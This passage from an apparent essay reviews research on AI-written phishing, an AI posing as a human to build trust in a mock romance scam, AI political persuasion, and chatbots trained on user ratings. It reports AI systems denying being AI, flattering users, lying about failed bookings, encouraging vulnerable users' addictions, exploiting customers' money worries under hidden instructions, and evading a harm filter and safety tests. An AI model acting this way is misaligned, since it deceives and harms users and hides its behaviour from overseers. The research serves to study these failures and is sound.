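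A senior researcher also wrote 100 tailored emails by hand, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. Of the 99 that arrived, 24 got a click. The researcher had the same information as the models, so the advantage must have come from using it better, which may include having a better idea of what academics in general find hard to resist. The models were small even for their time, so stronger ones have presumably closed some of the gap.

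Phishing templates also differ widely in how many recipients click. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation with ten simulated campaigns over eight months. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity training programs don't prevent employees from falling for phishing scams*, 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked a link to update their Outlook password, but 30.8 per cent clicked one about a change to the holiday policy. The holiday email had about 17 times the click rate, and choosing its subject required knowing only that employees care about their holidays.

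These figures show that a tailored email can beat a poor template without beating a good one. They come from different workplaces, so they don't show that choosing a good template always matters more than tailoring. Earlier exercises at the German university support the first point. In 2024, two password emails that weren't tailored to individuals got 5.3 and 7.0 per cent, more than either generic email in the experiment. However, they went to different sections of the staff, and training may have made people more careful since.

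A swindler doesn't have to choose between the two. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes per target when they worked by hand, so tailoring was worthwhile only for valuable victims. At three cents an email, tailoring a thousand messages costs $30 and, at the rates in the German experiment, brings about 45 more clicks, so it is now worthwhile even if it adds little. A click is a small request, though, and knowledge of the person may matter more or less when the request is for a vote or a donation.

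### When a language model builds the trust

Phishing emails are single messages, so those experiments can't show what happens when a language model talks to somebody for days. Gressel and colleagues tested this with non-romantic conversations that imitated the trust-building stage of a romance scam. They told 22 volunteers that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day over a week. One partner was a member of university staff, and the other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o that was instructed to deny being an AI.

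Both partners followed the same seven-day plan, based on scammers' playbooks, and on the last day asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46 per cent) installed the app the program recommended, and four (18 per cent) installed the one the human recommended. In questionnaires, the volunteers reported significantly more trust in the program (p = 0.007). They sent the program 70 to 80 per cent of their messages, and one called the conversations "almost addictive".

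The difference in trust is better established than the difference in installations. If everyone who installed the human's app also installed the program's, a gap of ten to four or wider would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. If nobody installed both, it would arise 18 per cent of the time. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game, while the program recommended a productivity tool. The partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular job, so a professional swindler might have done better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

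Every day the program received its instructions, summaries of its earlier conversations with each volunteer and the last 20 messages, so it could ask about an exam or a sick mother. It still sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself again, but volunteers accepted a casual apology for being forgetful. One volunteer praised it as a good listener who was interested in everything he said. Giving that impression requires attention to the last message more than knowledge of the person. To find out how much the summaries contributed, researchers would have to run the same program without them.

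The experiment shows that a script for building trust works at least as well when a language model follows it as when a briefly trained person does. But the volunteers were told to keep talking, so it can't show whether the program could have held the interest of a stranger who was free to ignore it.

Criminals were already using language models for parts of this work. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported that staff used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies. None described a model running the whole trust-building stage, and they said this was because forced labour was still cheaper. As in Herley's calculation, how swindlers run the fraud depends on the cost of a conversation, which has been falling for language models.

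The content of the conversations is also unlikely to reveal such a program, because the messages look like ordinary kindness until somebody asks for money. The researchers ran three commercial filters on 250 artificial conversations from the first two stages of a romance scam, and none of the filters correctly detected any of them. One flagged nearly a fifth, but for the wrong reasons, such as misclassifying friendly teasing as harassment.

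### Whose knowledge is in the script

Someone might object that scripted frauds do rely on a model of people, because every script reflects its author's. The forced worker who pastes in the next line may not understand why it works, but somebody decided that the invented woman should work in the beauty industry. On this view, the syndicate has a model of people but doesn't share it with the staff.

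This is right about the fraud as a whole, but it still matters who has the knowledge. A person or program with a good enough script can defraud strangers without being able to predict how any of them will behave. Anyone who inspected only the worker, or only the program that sends the emails, would therefore underestimate what that worker or program could do.

A scriptwriter need not understand people very well either, because she can find out what works by trial. Suppose a swindler sends each of ten templates to 200 people. At the click rates Ho and colleagues measured among employees, she would expect about four clicks on the worst template and 62 on the best. She can then send the best one to everybody without knowing why it works. Even this step doesn't require a person, because the program Heiding and colleagues built records who clicks and can use the results to revise its emails. The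 swindler ends up with a very limited generic model, which she can use to predict how the next thousand people will respond to these ten templates, but which is little help in predicting how they would respond to an eleventh.

A swindler who works by trial and error, like a cold reader watching for nods, can only choose among possibilities that somebody has already thought of. The emails about passwords and holidays were worth testing because the people who wrote them knew that employees have passwords and like holidays. A language model that writes its own templates gets the same kind of knowledge from its training text. A swindler without any such knowledge, who put words together at random, would have to send an enormous number of emails before anyone clicked.

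## AI persuasion: what knowing the person adds and what replying adds

A language model starts every conversation with plenty of general knowledge about what persuades people. Information about the person it is talking to might make it more persuasive, and so might that person's replies. Phishing experiments mostly test the effect of personal information. Researchers who study political persuasion have tested the effects of both, and they can ask people for their opinions instead of counting clicks.

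### Political arguments with 77,000 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. In most groups, a model then argued for a fixed position for two to ten turns, and participants rated the statement again. The researchers compared the average final rating with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of ten points means that average agreement was ten points higher than in the control group. That difference could result from everyone moving by ten points or from one person in five moving by fifty.

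Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking to the model. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than its message did, a gain of 41 per cent. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 per cent. These figures imply that the messages moved opinions by about seven points and the conversations by about ten. A short message written in advance, for no particular reader, therefore had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

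Information about the person made much less difference. The researchers tried three ways of using it. The simplest was to give the model the participant's first rating and their reasons for holding that opinion. They also trained models on earlier conversations together with these two items and nine others, such as age, gender and party. Finally, they trained a separate program to predict how persuasive a reply would be to a particular participant. The chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and the program picked the most promising. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), less than a twentieth of the 9.4 points by which the average conversation moved people. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

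General knowledge of which replies persuade people helped more than personal data, at least for the weaker models. A similar program used no personal data and picked replies based on what tended to change minds in 56,283 earlier conversations. It added 2.32 points to the effect of open models and 0.63 points to the effect of commercial ones.

The 0.43 points measure only what advance information adds for a persuader who already gets live reactions. A model without personal data could still learn what a participant thought by talking with him. His explanation of his opinion was probably the most useful item in the file, and many people would give that explanation in their first reply anyway. In a psychic's terms, the experiment compared hot reading with cold reading, and hot reading was only slightly better.

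Telling models to use the conversation to learn about the person did not help much either. Of the eight strategies the researchers gave the models, concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing, in which a campaigner asks about the other person's experiences and listens without judging, did worse than the plain instruction. So did moral reframing, which ties the argument to values the listener already holds. These models gained nothing from being told to draw people out, though a better listener might have.

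### When personal information helps, and when it backfires

Other experiments have found more benefit. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 beat human opponents in debates when it had basic demographic information about the person it was arguing with. This result compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it doesn't directly measure what the information added. The samples were also much smaller. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists 300 participants for the comparison with personal data and 300 for the one without. An experiment of that size could easily miss a benefit of half a point on a 100-point scale, and if it does find a benefit, the estimate may be far too high.

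Personalisation can also go wrong. For *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans six short posts for six cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. People or GPT-4.5 wrote the posts. Some were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to somebody very different. An older, religious, right-wing man might get an appeal meant for young, left-wing women with no religion. These falsely personalised posts resemble the decoys in tests of mediums, except that a fair decoy would be meant for somebody similar to the reader.

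In the first experiment, with 658 people, the falsely personalised posts raised the least money, and the accurately personalised ones did no better than the generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, the accurately personalised posts did best, raising 13.7 per cent of the bonus per post, compared with 11.1 per cent for generic posts and 11.0 per cent for falsely personalised ones. Both experiments used the same posts by GPT-4.5, so the difference in results must come from the new human writers, the new participants or chance. Accurate personalisation raised about a quarter of a cent more per post in the second experiment, and people may be less easily swayed when more is at stake.

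The harm from a wrong guess is clearer in readers' ratings of the AI posts. In the second experiment, they rated the generic and the accurately personalised posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7, but gave the falsely personalised ones only 4.55. For posts by human writers, whether the personalisation fitted the reader made no significant difference, perhaps because people tailored their posts less obviously. A persuader who doesn't know her reader may therefore do better to write for a general audience than to guess who he is, though in a conversation she can wait for him to tell her about himself.

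### More turns and more facts

The advantage of conversation over a 200-word message could have causes other than feedback. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied in 2025 lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about one. The conversations also gave the model room for more arguments.

The amount of material a persuader provides matters a great deal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, against human persuaders. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses for changing minds. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters needed about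 a minute and a half to write 54 words.

The researchers then slowed the AI down to the debaters' speed and limited its messages to about the length of theirs. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had meanwhile spent about eight hours practising against it and studying its methods. The restricted AI had almost as many turns per conversation as the unrestricted one, 6.4 compared with 6.5, so the amount of feedback from participants cannot explain the difference. The number of claims might explain it, since the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12.

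Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted almost 90 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Whether the claims were true made little difference. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may look like a strong case. A third explanation is that the more arguments a model makes, the more likely it is to include one that a particular participant finds convincing. If each argument had a one-in-ten chance of persuading him, 12 independent arguments would give a 72 per cent chance that at least one would work, and 37 would give a 98 per cent chance. Making many arguments could then substitute for knowing the person.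 Somebody who knew him well could choose the right argument, but a model that can write 1,900 words in a few seconds doesn't need to know which one it is. The data can't show which explanation is correct.

The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations, but these conversations changed opinions no more than the fact-based ones did. Even professional fundraisers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, fell 5.9 points short of the AI. But the participants were strangers communicating by text, so fundraisers used to watching faces lost much of their usual feedback.

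It is less clear whether extra facts explain the whole advantage of conversation over a static message. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. At that rate, a conversation with GPT-4o would have needed about ten more claims than its static message to explain its 2.94-point advantage, and one with GPT-4.5 would have needed about twelve more. The average conversation across all models contained only 5.6 claims. Some models made far more, but something else may also have contributed. The 0.30-point rate comes from comparing different strategies within conversations, so it may not apply when comparing conversations with written messages.

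In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 43 people, mostly young adults recruited through a university, the same five arguments and five facts about recycling or public transport. Fourteen people read them in an essay, 14 got them from a chatbot, and the rest played a text-based game that contained them. Afterwards, 79 per cent of the chatbot group said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29 per cent of the essay readers. In both of these groups, 29 per cent said they were more likely to act.

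Each group had only 14 people, so 79 per cent is 11 people and 29 per cent is four. The participants also judged for themselves whether they had changed, and people who enjoyed a conversation may overestimate its effect. Even so, the difference in importance is larger than chance would usually produce, and extra facts can't explain it.

It still may not come from the chatbot's use of feedback. In the example Alavi and colleagues print, the chatbot says that commuters save over $10,000 a year by giving up driving and asks what the participant would do with the money. He replies that he would buy a laptop and a phone. He has imagined the benefit for himself, and he could have done so even if the chatbot had never read his answer. A conversation makes the target think and write, and it also lets the persuader adapt, but only the adapting is feedback in the sense used here.

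The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, which covers seven studies with 17,422 participants, finds no significant difference between conversations and single messages in how far AI outperforms human persuaders. This does not show whether replying makes AI more persuasive, because conversation could help AI and humans equally. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) compares prepared paragraphs with live discussions on Telegram, but the discussions had no fixed content, so the two groups may not have seen the same arguments.

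### Replaying the conversation to somebody else

Replaying a conversation to a second person would isolate the effect of the chatbot's use of feedback. Suppose Anna argues with a chatbot about rent control and it sends her seven messages. Researchers then show the same messages, in the same order, to Ben, who started with the same opinion. He types a reply to each, so he has to think about his answers as Anna did, but his replies don't affect the messages. If Anna changes her mind more than Ben does, on average over many such pairs, the chatbot's adaptation to her replies must have helped. Psychologists call this a yoked control, because what happens to one participant determines what happens to another.

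This comparison can overstate the benefit of feedback. In the donation experiment, if Anna mentioned her landlord, the chatbot's next message may mention him too, and Ben will notice that it doesn't respond to anything he said. He may then resist more than he would have resisted a generic text, so the difference between Anna and Ben would partly reflect this obvious mismatch.

A third group would help to separate the two. The chatbot would write each message without seeing the participant's replies, given only the issue, the position it must argue for and its own earlier messages. The limits on length and the number of facts would stay the same. The messages would not be tailored to the participant, but they also would not contain details about someone else, such as a stranger's landlord. If this group did as well as Anna's, reading the replies would not have made the chatbot more persuasive.

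Such an experiment would be feasible. If final ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points among people who started with the same opinion, researchers would need about 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, roughly the whole advantage of conversation in the 2025 experiments. Detecting a one-point difference would require about 6,300 per group. Those experiments had more than enough people for either. No published study of AI persuasion appears to have used a replayed conversation in this way, so nobody knows how much of the advantage comes from feedback.

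The closest evidence comes from experiments that varied the content of conversations. In one, reported in *Just the facts*, GPT-4 tried to talk 1,297 people out of conspiracy theories, using eight versions of the conversation that differed in key features. Most versions still reduced belief, which suggests the effect doesn't depend on any single refinement, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the chatbot stopped reading the replies.

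### A game in which the wrong fact loses

A model arguing about politics loses little by saying too much, because nearly everything it says supports the same side. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), Moore, Cooper and colleagues designed a game in which a persuader who says too much loses. The game tested whether a persuader can find out what someone knows and values, work out which facts would change their mind, and tell them only those.

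The persuader must get a target to choose one of three proposals, for instance on AI policy. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't change each of three things, such as the speed of development, safety and public trust, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of the three things, and he chooses the proposal that best fits those preferences, based on the facts he knows.

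Here is a simple case, in which the target likes all three things and the persuader wants him to choose A.

| Proposal | What the target knows | Score at the start | What he doesn't know | Score if he learns everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect on safety or trust | 0 | Faster development (+1) | 1 |
| B | No effect on safety | 0 | Faster development (+1), more trust (+1) | 2 |
| C | Faster development (+1), no effect on trust | 1 | Less safety (−1) | 0 |

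The target initially prefers C. If the persuader tells him everything, he will choose B. She wins only if he chooses A, so she must tell him that A speeds up development and C reduces safety, and not mention B. If he disliked fast development, the same fact about A would count against A, so she has to know his values before she can choose which facts to tell him.

In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" version, she has to ask him or infer it from what he says.

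Chance is a poor strategy in this game. Two of the nine facts must come out and two must not. A persuader who names *n* facts at random, possibly repeating herself, wins with a probability of

(7/9)ⁿ × (1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ)

where the first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts and the second is the chance of then including both useful ones. This reaches its maximum of 7.5 per cent at six facts.

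In the first experiment, the target was a program that Moore and colleagues call a rational bot. It answered questions truthfully, never volunteered information, and changed its choice only when the facts required it, so flattery and eloquence had no effect. If two proposals tied for the best score, it kept the one it had preferred earlier. The persuaders were 124 people and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

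In the second experiment, people replaced the bot but played a role with assigned values. In the third, they used their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a questionnaire. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot (about 200 games in each cell) | o3 | 6% | 65% |
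| | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% of 43 | 66% of 35 |
| | People | 34% of 44 | 35% of 62 |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% of 23 | 94% of 18 |
| | People | 37% of 57 | 54% of 48 |

Against the bot, o3 chose facts very well when it could see the target's values, but did no better than guessing when it had to find them out. In the hidden games it asked 4.7 questions on average, not many fewer than the human persuaders' 6.1, but it revealed 5.3 facts, compared with their 2.5. It won 6 per cent of these games, while someone who named five facts at random would win about 7 per cent. The human persuaders won 29 per cent, while someone who named two or three facts at random would win 2 to 5 per cent, so their questions must have helped them choose.

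In one hidden game, o3 began by telling the bot that proposal A would speed up development and raise public trust. Several messages later, it asked about the bot's values and learned that the bot disliked both effects. It then claimed that A's effect on safety was much larger than the other two, although the game doesn't assign sizes to effects. The bot ignored this claim, though a person might have believed it.

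When the targets were people, o3 did much better in the hidden games, though it asked almost no questions. It averaged 0.4 questions per game when the targets had assigned values and 0.6 when they had their own, while human persuaders averaged 1.6 and 1.3. In the hidden games, o3 scored higher than the human persuaders in both experiments, but neither difference was significant. In the revealed games, it scored significantly higher in both.

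People often volunteer what they want, so o3 may have learned this without asking. To test whether it used this to choose its facts, Moore and colleagues worked out what the rational bot would have chosen after each conversation. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51 per cent of the people but would have persuaded the bot only 2 per cent of the time, the same rate as the human persuaders. Most of the successes therefore relied on something other than selecting the right facts.

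The targets weren't necessarily foolish. When two proposals tied, the bot kept its earlier choice, while a person could do the persuader a favour without losing anything. In about a fifth of games, the person's choice was better for him, given all the facts, than the bot's would have been. But when people used their own values, a persuader could also change what they cared about. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which might make someone who favours safety reconsider.

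These experiments are much less precise than the ones with the bot. The researchers excluded games in which the target's first choice did not match his assigned or estimated values. Together with unfinished games, this removed more than half of the 413 games in the second experiment and almost two-thirds of the 422 in the third. The persuader couldn't have caused the mismatches, because the target made his first choice before any conversation, but the exclusions left very few games for some comparisons. The 94 per cent is 17 games out of 18, and even if those games were independent, the true rate could be as low as about 73 per cent. When the researchers include the mismatched games, the difference between o3's hidden and revealed results in the third experiment is no longer significant, but its advantage over human persuaders in the revealed games remains.

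Moore and colleagues think that o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive moves, whereas people can also reason about how a particular belief or desire causes a choice. They point out that other explanations also fit the results. The model may have trouble planning over several steps or keeping track of who knows what. It may also have learned from ordinary human conversation to expect a cooperative partner, which the bot was not. The program that classified messages as questions or facts also made some mistakes. Oddly, people did no better against the bot when they could see its values, which suggests that many of them found the game confusing.

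An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, had failed the hidden game in the same way. Much stronger models have appeared since o3, and they are better at planning over many steps, so a current model might well learn to ask first. The newer models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026 were very persuasive, but their task did not require them to find out anything first.

The game helps explain why personal information added 59 percentage points to o3's result against the bot but less than half a point to the models' results in the political experiments. The information matters more when a wrong argument can do damage. If the persuader can make 37 claims and the target ignores the ones that don't interest him, she has little reason to find out which ones do. But if a single unwelcome fact can make him choose a rival proposal, she needs to know what he wants. A car salesman has the same problem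 when the features he praises would lead the customer to buy a cheaper car from another dealer.

None of the three experiments withheld the replies from o3, so we can't tell from them how much feedback contributed to its success. They show that a system can persuade people without questioning them and without the careful selection of facts that an accurate model of each person would allow.

### Reading a person's pulse

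A chatbot normally receives only what a person types. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested one that also received data about the person's body. Twenty-four people each had four spoken conversations in a virtual-reality headset with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they had chosen. Sensors in the headset measured their heart rate and pupil size, the same sort of signal a palm reader uses when she feels a client's hand tense. In half of the conversations, the model received a summary of these measurements at every turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone.

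Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53 per cent) and in 12 of 46 without them (26 per cent). On a seven-point scale of agreement, the shift was 0.57 points larger with the signals. The researchers told participants what the chatbot was receiving only after the first two conversations. In those two, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them. After the disclosure this difference shrank to 0.33 points, but participants may also have been getting tired of arguing with a chatbot.

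The 53 and 26 per cent figures come from all four conversations, so in about half of them the participants had already heard about the sensors. The topics also differed from one conversation to the next, and 24 people are too few for these differences to even out reliably.

A more serious problem is that the model received the measurements and the instructions together, and the combination changed its style. With the signals, 68 per cent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 per cent without them, and the conversations were slightly shorter. People may have found plain statements more convincing than repeated questions. If so, the chatbot could have done as well without the signals by asking everyone fewer questions.

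In a preliminary test by Wei and colleagues, judges looked for signs that the model was adapting to emotion. They found such signs in nearly all replies when the model had both the measurements and the instructions, but in only 15 per cent when it had the instructions alone. The measurements therefore affected what the model wrote. The judges did not test whether the model had interpreted them correctly, however, and a fast pulse can come from anger, interest or a tight headset.

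The researchers could use a decoy here as well, by sending the model another participant's measurements in some conversations, with the same instructions. If people moved towards the model's position just as often as when it received their own measurements, its advantage would have come from the style that the numbers prompted, not from information about their heartbeat.

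## AI systems trained on people's reactions

In most of the persuasion experiments, a participant's replies could change the chatbot's next message but were not used to retrain it. Developers also retrain chatbots on users' reactions, so an answer that pleased one user can affect what millions of later users read.

### From ratings to behaviour

To train a chatbot on ratings, developers have it answer many messages and ask users or paid raters to judge the answers. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside the chatbot to make it more likely to give answers like the popular ones and less likely to give answers like the unpopular ones. This process is repeated with new answers from the adjusted chatbot. No one ever instructs the system to work out what a user believes or wants.

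Raters can't judge every answer, so developers usually train a second program, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when RLHF makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's mistakes. Such agreement, like flattery in general, is usually called sycophancy.

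In the simplest case, the reward model scores every answer that accepts the mistake *d* points higher than every answer that corrects it. Training then changes the odds of an agreeing answer as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(βd)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the chatbot agrees with a mistake 20 per cent of the time, which is odds of one to four, and agreement scores one point more than correction. After training, the chatbot will agree 40 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 65 per cent with β = 2. If correction scores one point more instead, agreement falls to 8 per cent with β = 1. The same procedure can therefore make a chatbot more or less sycophantic, depending on which response the reward model scores higher.

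Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that accepted the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. The accepting replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers had a chatbot write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with the user became more common on the questions where accepting replies had scored higher and less common on the others.

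People may reward sycophancy because they don't notice it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. They readily objected to a chatbot that claimed false authority, but often missed flattery or took it for ordinary politeness. A few preferred the manipulative reply even after recognising the manipulation, because it was comforting or convenient.

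Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate the answers to their own questions, because they share the mistake. The researchers haven't tested this, but anyone who presses a thumbs-up button in their own conversation is giving this kind of rating.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far such training could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot with safety training that initially behaved well in nearly all their tests. Language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on both groups, then repeated the process with the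 new version until the ratings stopped rising.

They used four settings:

| Setting | What earns a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encouraging the user in a habit such as gambling, drinking or theft | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking system has failed, which the user can't see | To claim that the booking went through, or to talk him out of the trip |
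| Advice | Getting a hesitant user to try something harmful, which he then enjoys | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreeing with the opinion implied by the user's question | To agree more strongly, even with extreme views |

In one of the therapy conversations, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction said she was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

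This behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though it contradicted the chatbot's safety training. The researchers also saw it in Google's open Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large.

### Finding the vulnerable minority

Many people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction would rate it poorly if it told them to carry on. Williams and colleagues therefore ran versions of the therapy setting in which most users rewarded sensible advice and only a minority rewarded encouragement to continue. Even when that minority was 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

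An invented example shows why ratings favour this. Suppose a vulnerable user gives encouragement 9 out of 10 and sensible advice 3, while everybody else gives encouragement 2 and sensible advice 8. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, the average ratings are:

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 7.90 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 8.02 |

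Training that raises ratings will tend to produce a system that singles out the vulnerable users, because this gives the highest average rating. A developer would have trouble noticing, since the average rises by only 0.12 points and 98 per cent of conversations look fine.

To do this, the chatbot had to tell the two groups apart. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those in a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The notes on a vulnerable user included, for example, that he tended to follow suggestions without questioning them. A language model's original training text covers gullible people well enough for it to infer what that implies, so this version doesn't show how much the chatbot learned from the ratings.

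Williams and colleagues had the same worry and tried other cues, with half of the users vulnerable. In one version, the notes on the two groups differed only in favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to manipulate the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called vulnerable users gullible. Ordinary text doesn't link liking red with wanting encouragement to gamble, so the chatbot must have learned the connection from the ratings. The researchers think the word "gullible" may have made it more careful at first.

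In another version, vulnerable users and other users started with identical descriptions and messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they continued the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others. A cold reader sorts people in much the same way, by bringing up a topic and watching the client's face.

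The chatbot had therefore learned from training feedback to classify people implicitly. It received only ratings, never a list of vulnerable users, and nobody had designed a component to detect vulnerability. After training, it could classify a new person from a cue in his description or reply, before he had rated anything.

These users were simulated, however, and in most settings the replies were rated by the same language model that the researchers had started training from. Real people are less consistent than simulated users, among whom everybody who likes red wants the same thing. Some settings were also artificial, since the booking system always failed and the harmful actions always turned out to be enjoyable. Williams and colleagues considered training on real people too costly and, in settings like these, possibly unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues, published at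 about the same time, in which training on feedback from human raters led models to mislead the raters about whether factual answers and code were correct.

The starting chatbot had also been trained on a great deal of writing about people, including text about addiction, temptation and what friends say to be supportive. The colour experiment shows that a system can learn from ratings whom to manipulate, but the system may already have learned how to manipulate people from that earlier text.

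### Customers who disclose a weakness

Current chatbots can exploit a person's weakness without being trained on that person's reactions or those of similar people. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models play a company's customer assistant. Without further instructions, each model first recommended one of two options in everyday situations, such as a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. The researchers then told the model, in instructions hidden from the customer, to get the customer to take the other option.

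Fourteen of the models pushed the company's option. One of them had recommended the refund in all 20 trials before the instruction, but afterwards it told a customer with hardly any money to take the voucher, and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

To test whether the models targeted weaknesses, Jiang and colleagues wrote two versions of each customer's message that differed by one sentence, which said either that money was extremely tight or that it was not an issue. Among the nine open models, the instruction increased the share of replies that used the customer's situation as a reason to accept by 10.4 percentage points more when money was tight than when it was not an issue. The difference between anxious and calm customers was 6.7 points. Admitting to little knowledge of the subject had the opposite effect, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. Twelve of the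 15 models exploited money worries or distress.

The models also varied their tactics. They mostly offered anxious customers relief from their worries, and told those short of money that the purchase would save money or was an investment. A human salesman would know to do this too, and a language model can learn it from text about salesmen. Once a customer had mentioned his weakness, the models needed only general knowledge of people to choose a tactic.

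The researchers counted what the assistants wrote and did not test whether customers would have followed the advice. The conversations were invented and only one message long. The behaviour isn't inevitable, since GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1 per cent of its replies. For GPT-5.4-mini, the difference for money worries was reversed. The instruction increased the share of replies that used the customer's finances as a reason to accept, but the increase was 6.7 percentage points smaller when money was tight than when it was not an issue.

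These results suggest that the chatbot in the therapy experiment had little to learn about how to manipulate people. Its safety training discouraged it from doing so, and it learned from the ratings when to do it anyway.

### Attempts to prevent the manipulation

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when safety examples made up to three-quarters of the training material.

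The other approach was to have a separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users may never realise that a remark about the weather hid a software fault, whereas they can discover a false booking when they get to the airport.

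Standard safety tests did little to detect the problem. The chatbot trained on a user group in which 2 per cent were vulnerable got the same scores for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training, because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Mixing in safety training improved the scores, but the therapy chatbot remained nearly as harmful.

The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified encouraging a vulnerable user by appealing to his wellbeing. Such explanations don't necessarily reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so a developer can't rely on them to tell whether the model is manipulating people.

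### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

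OpenAI said that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

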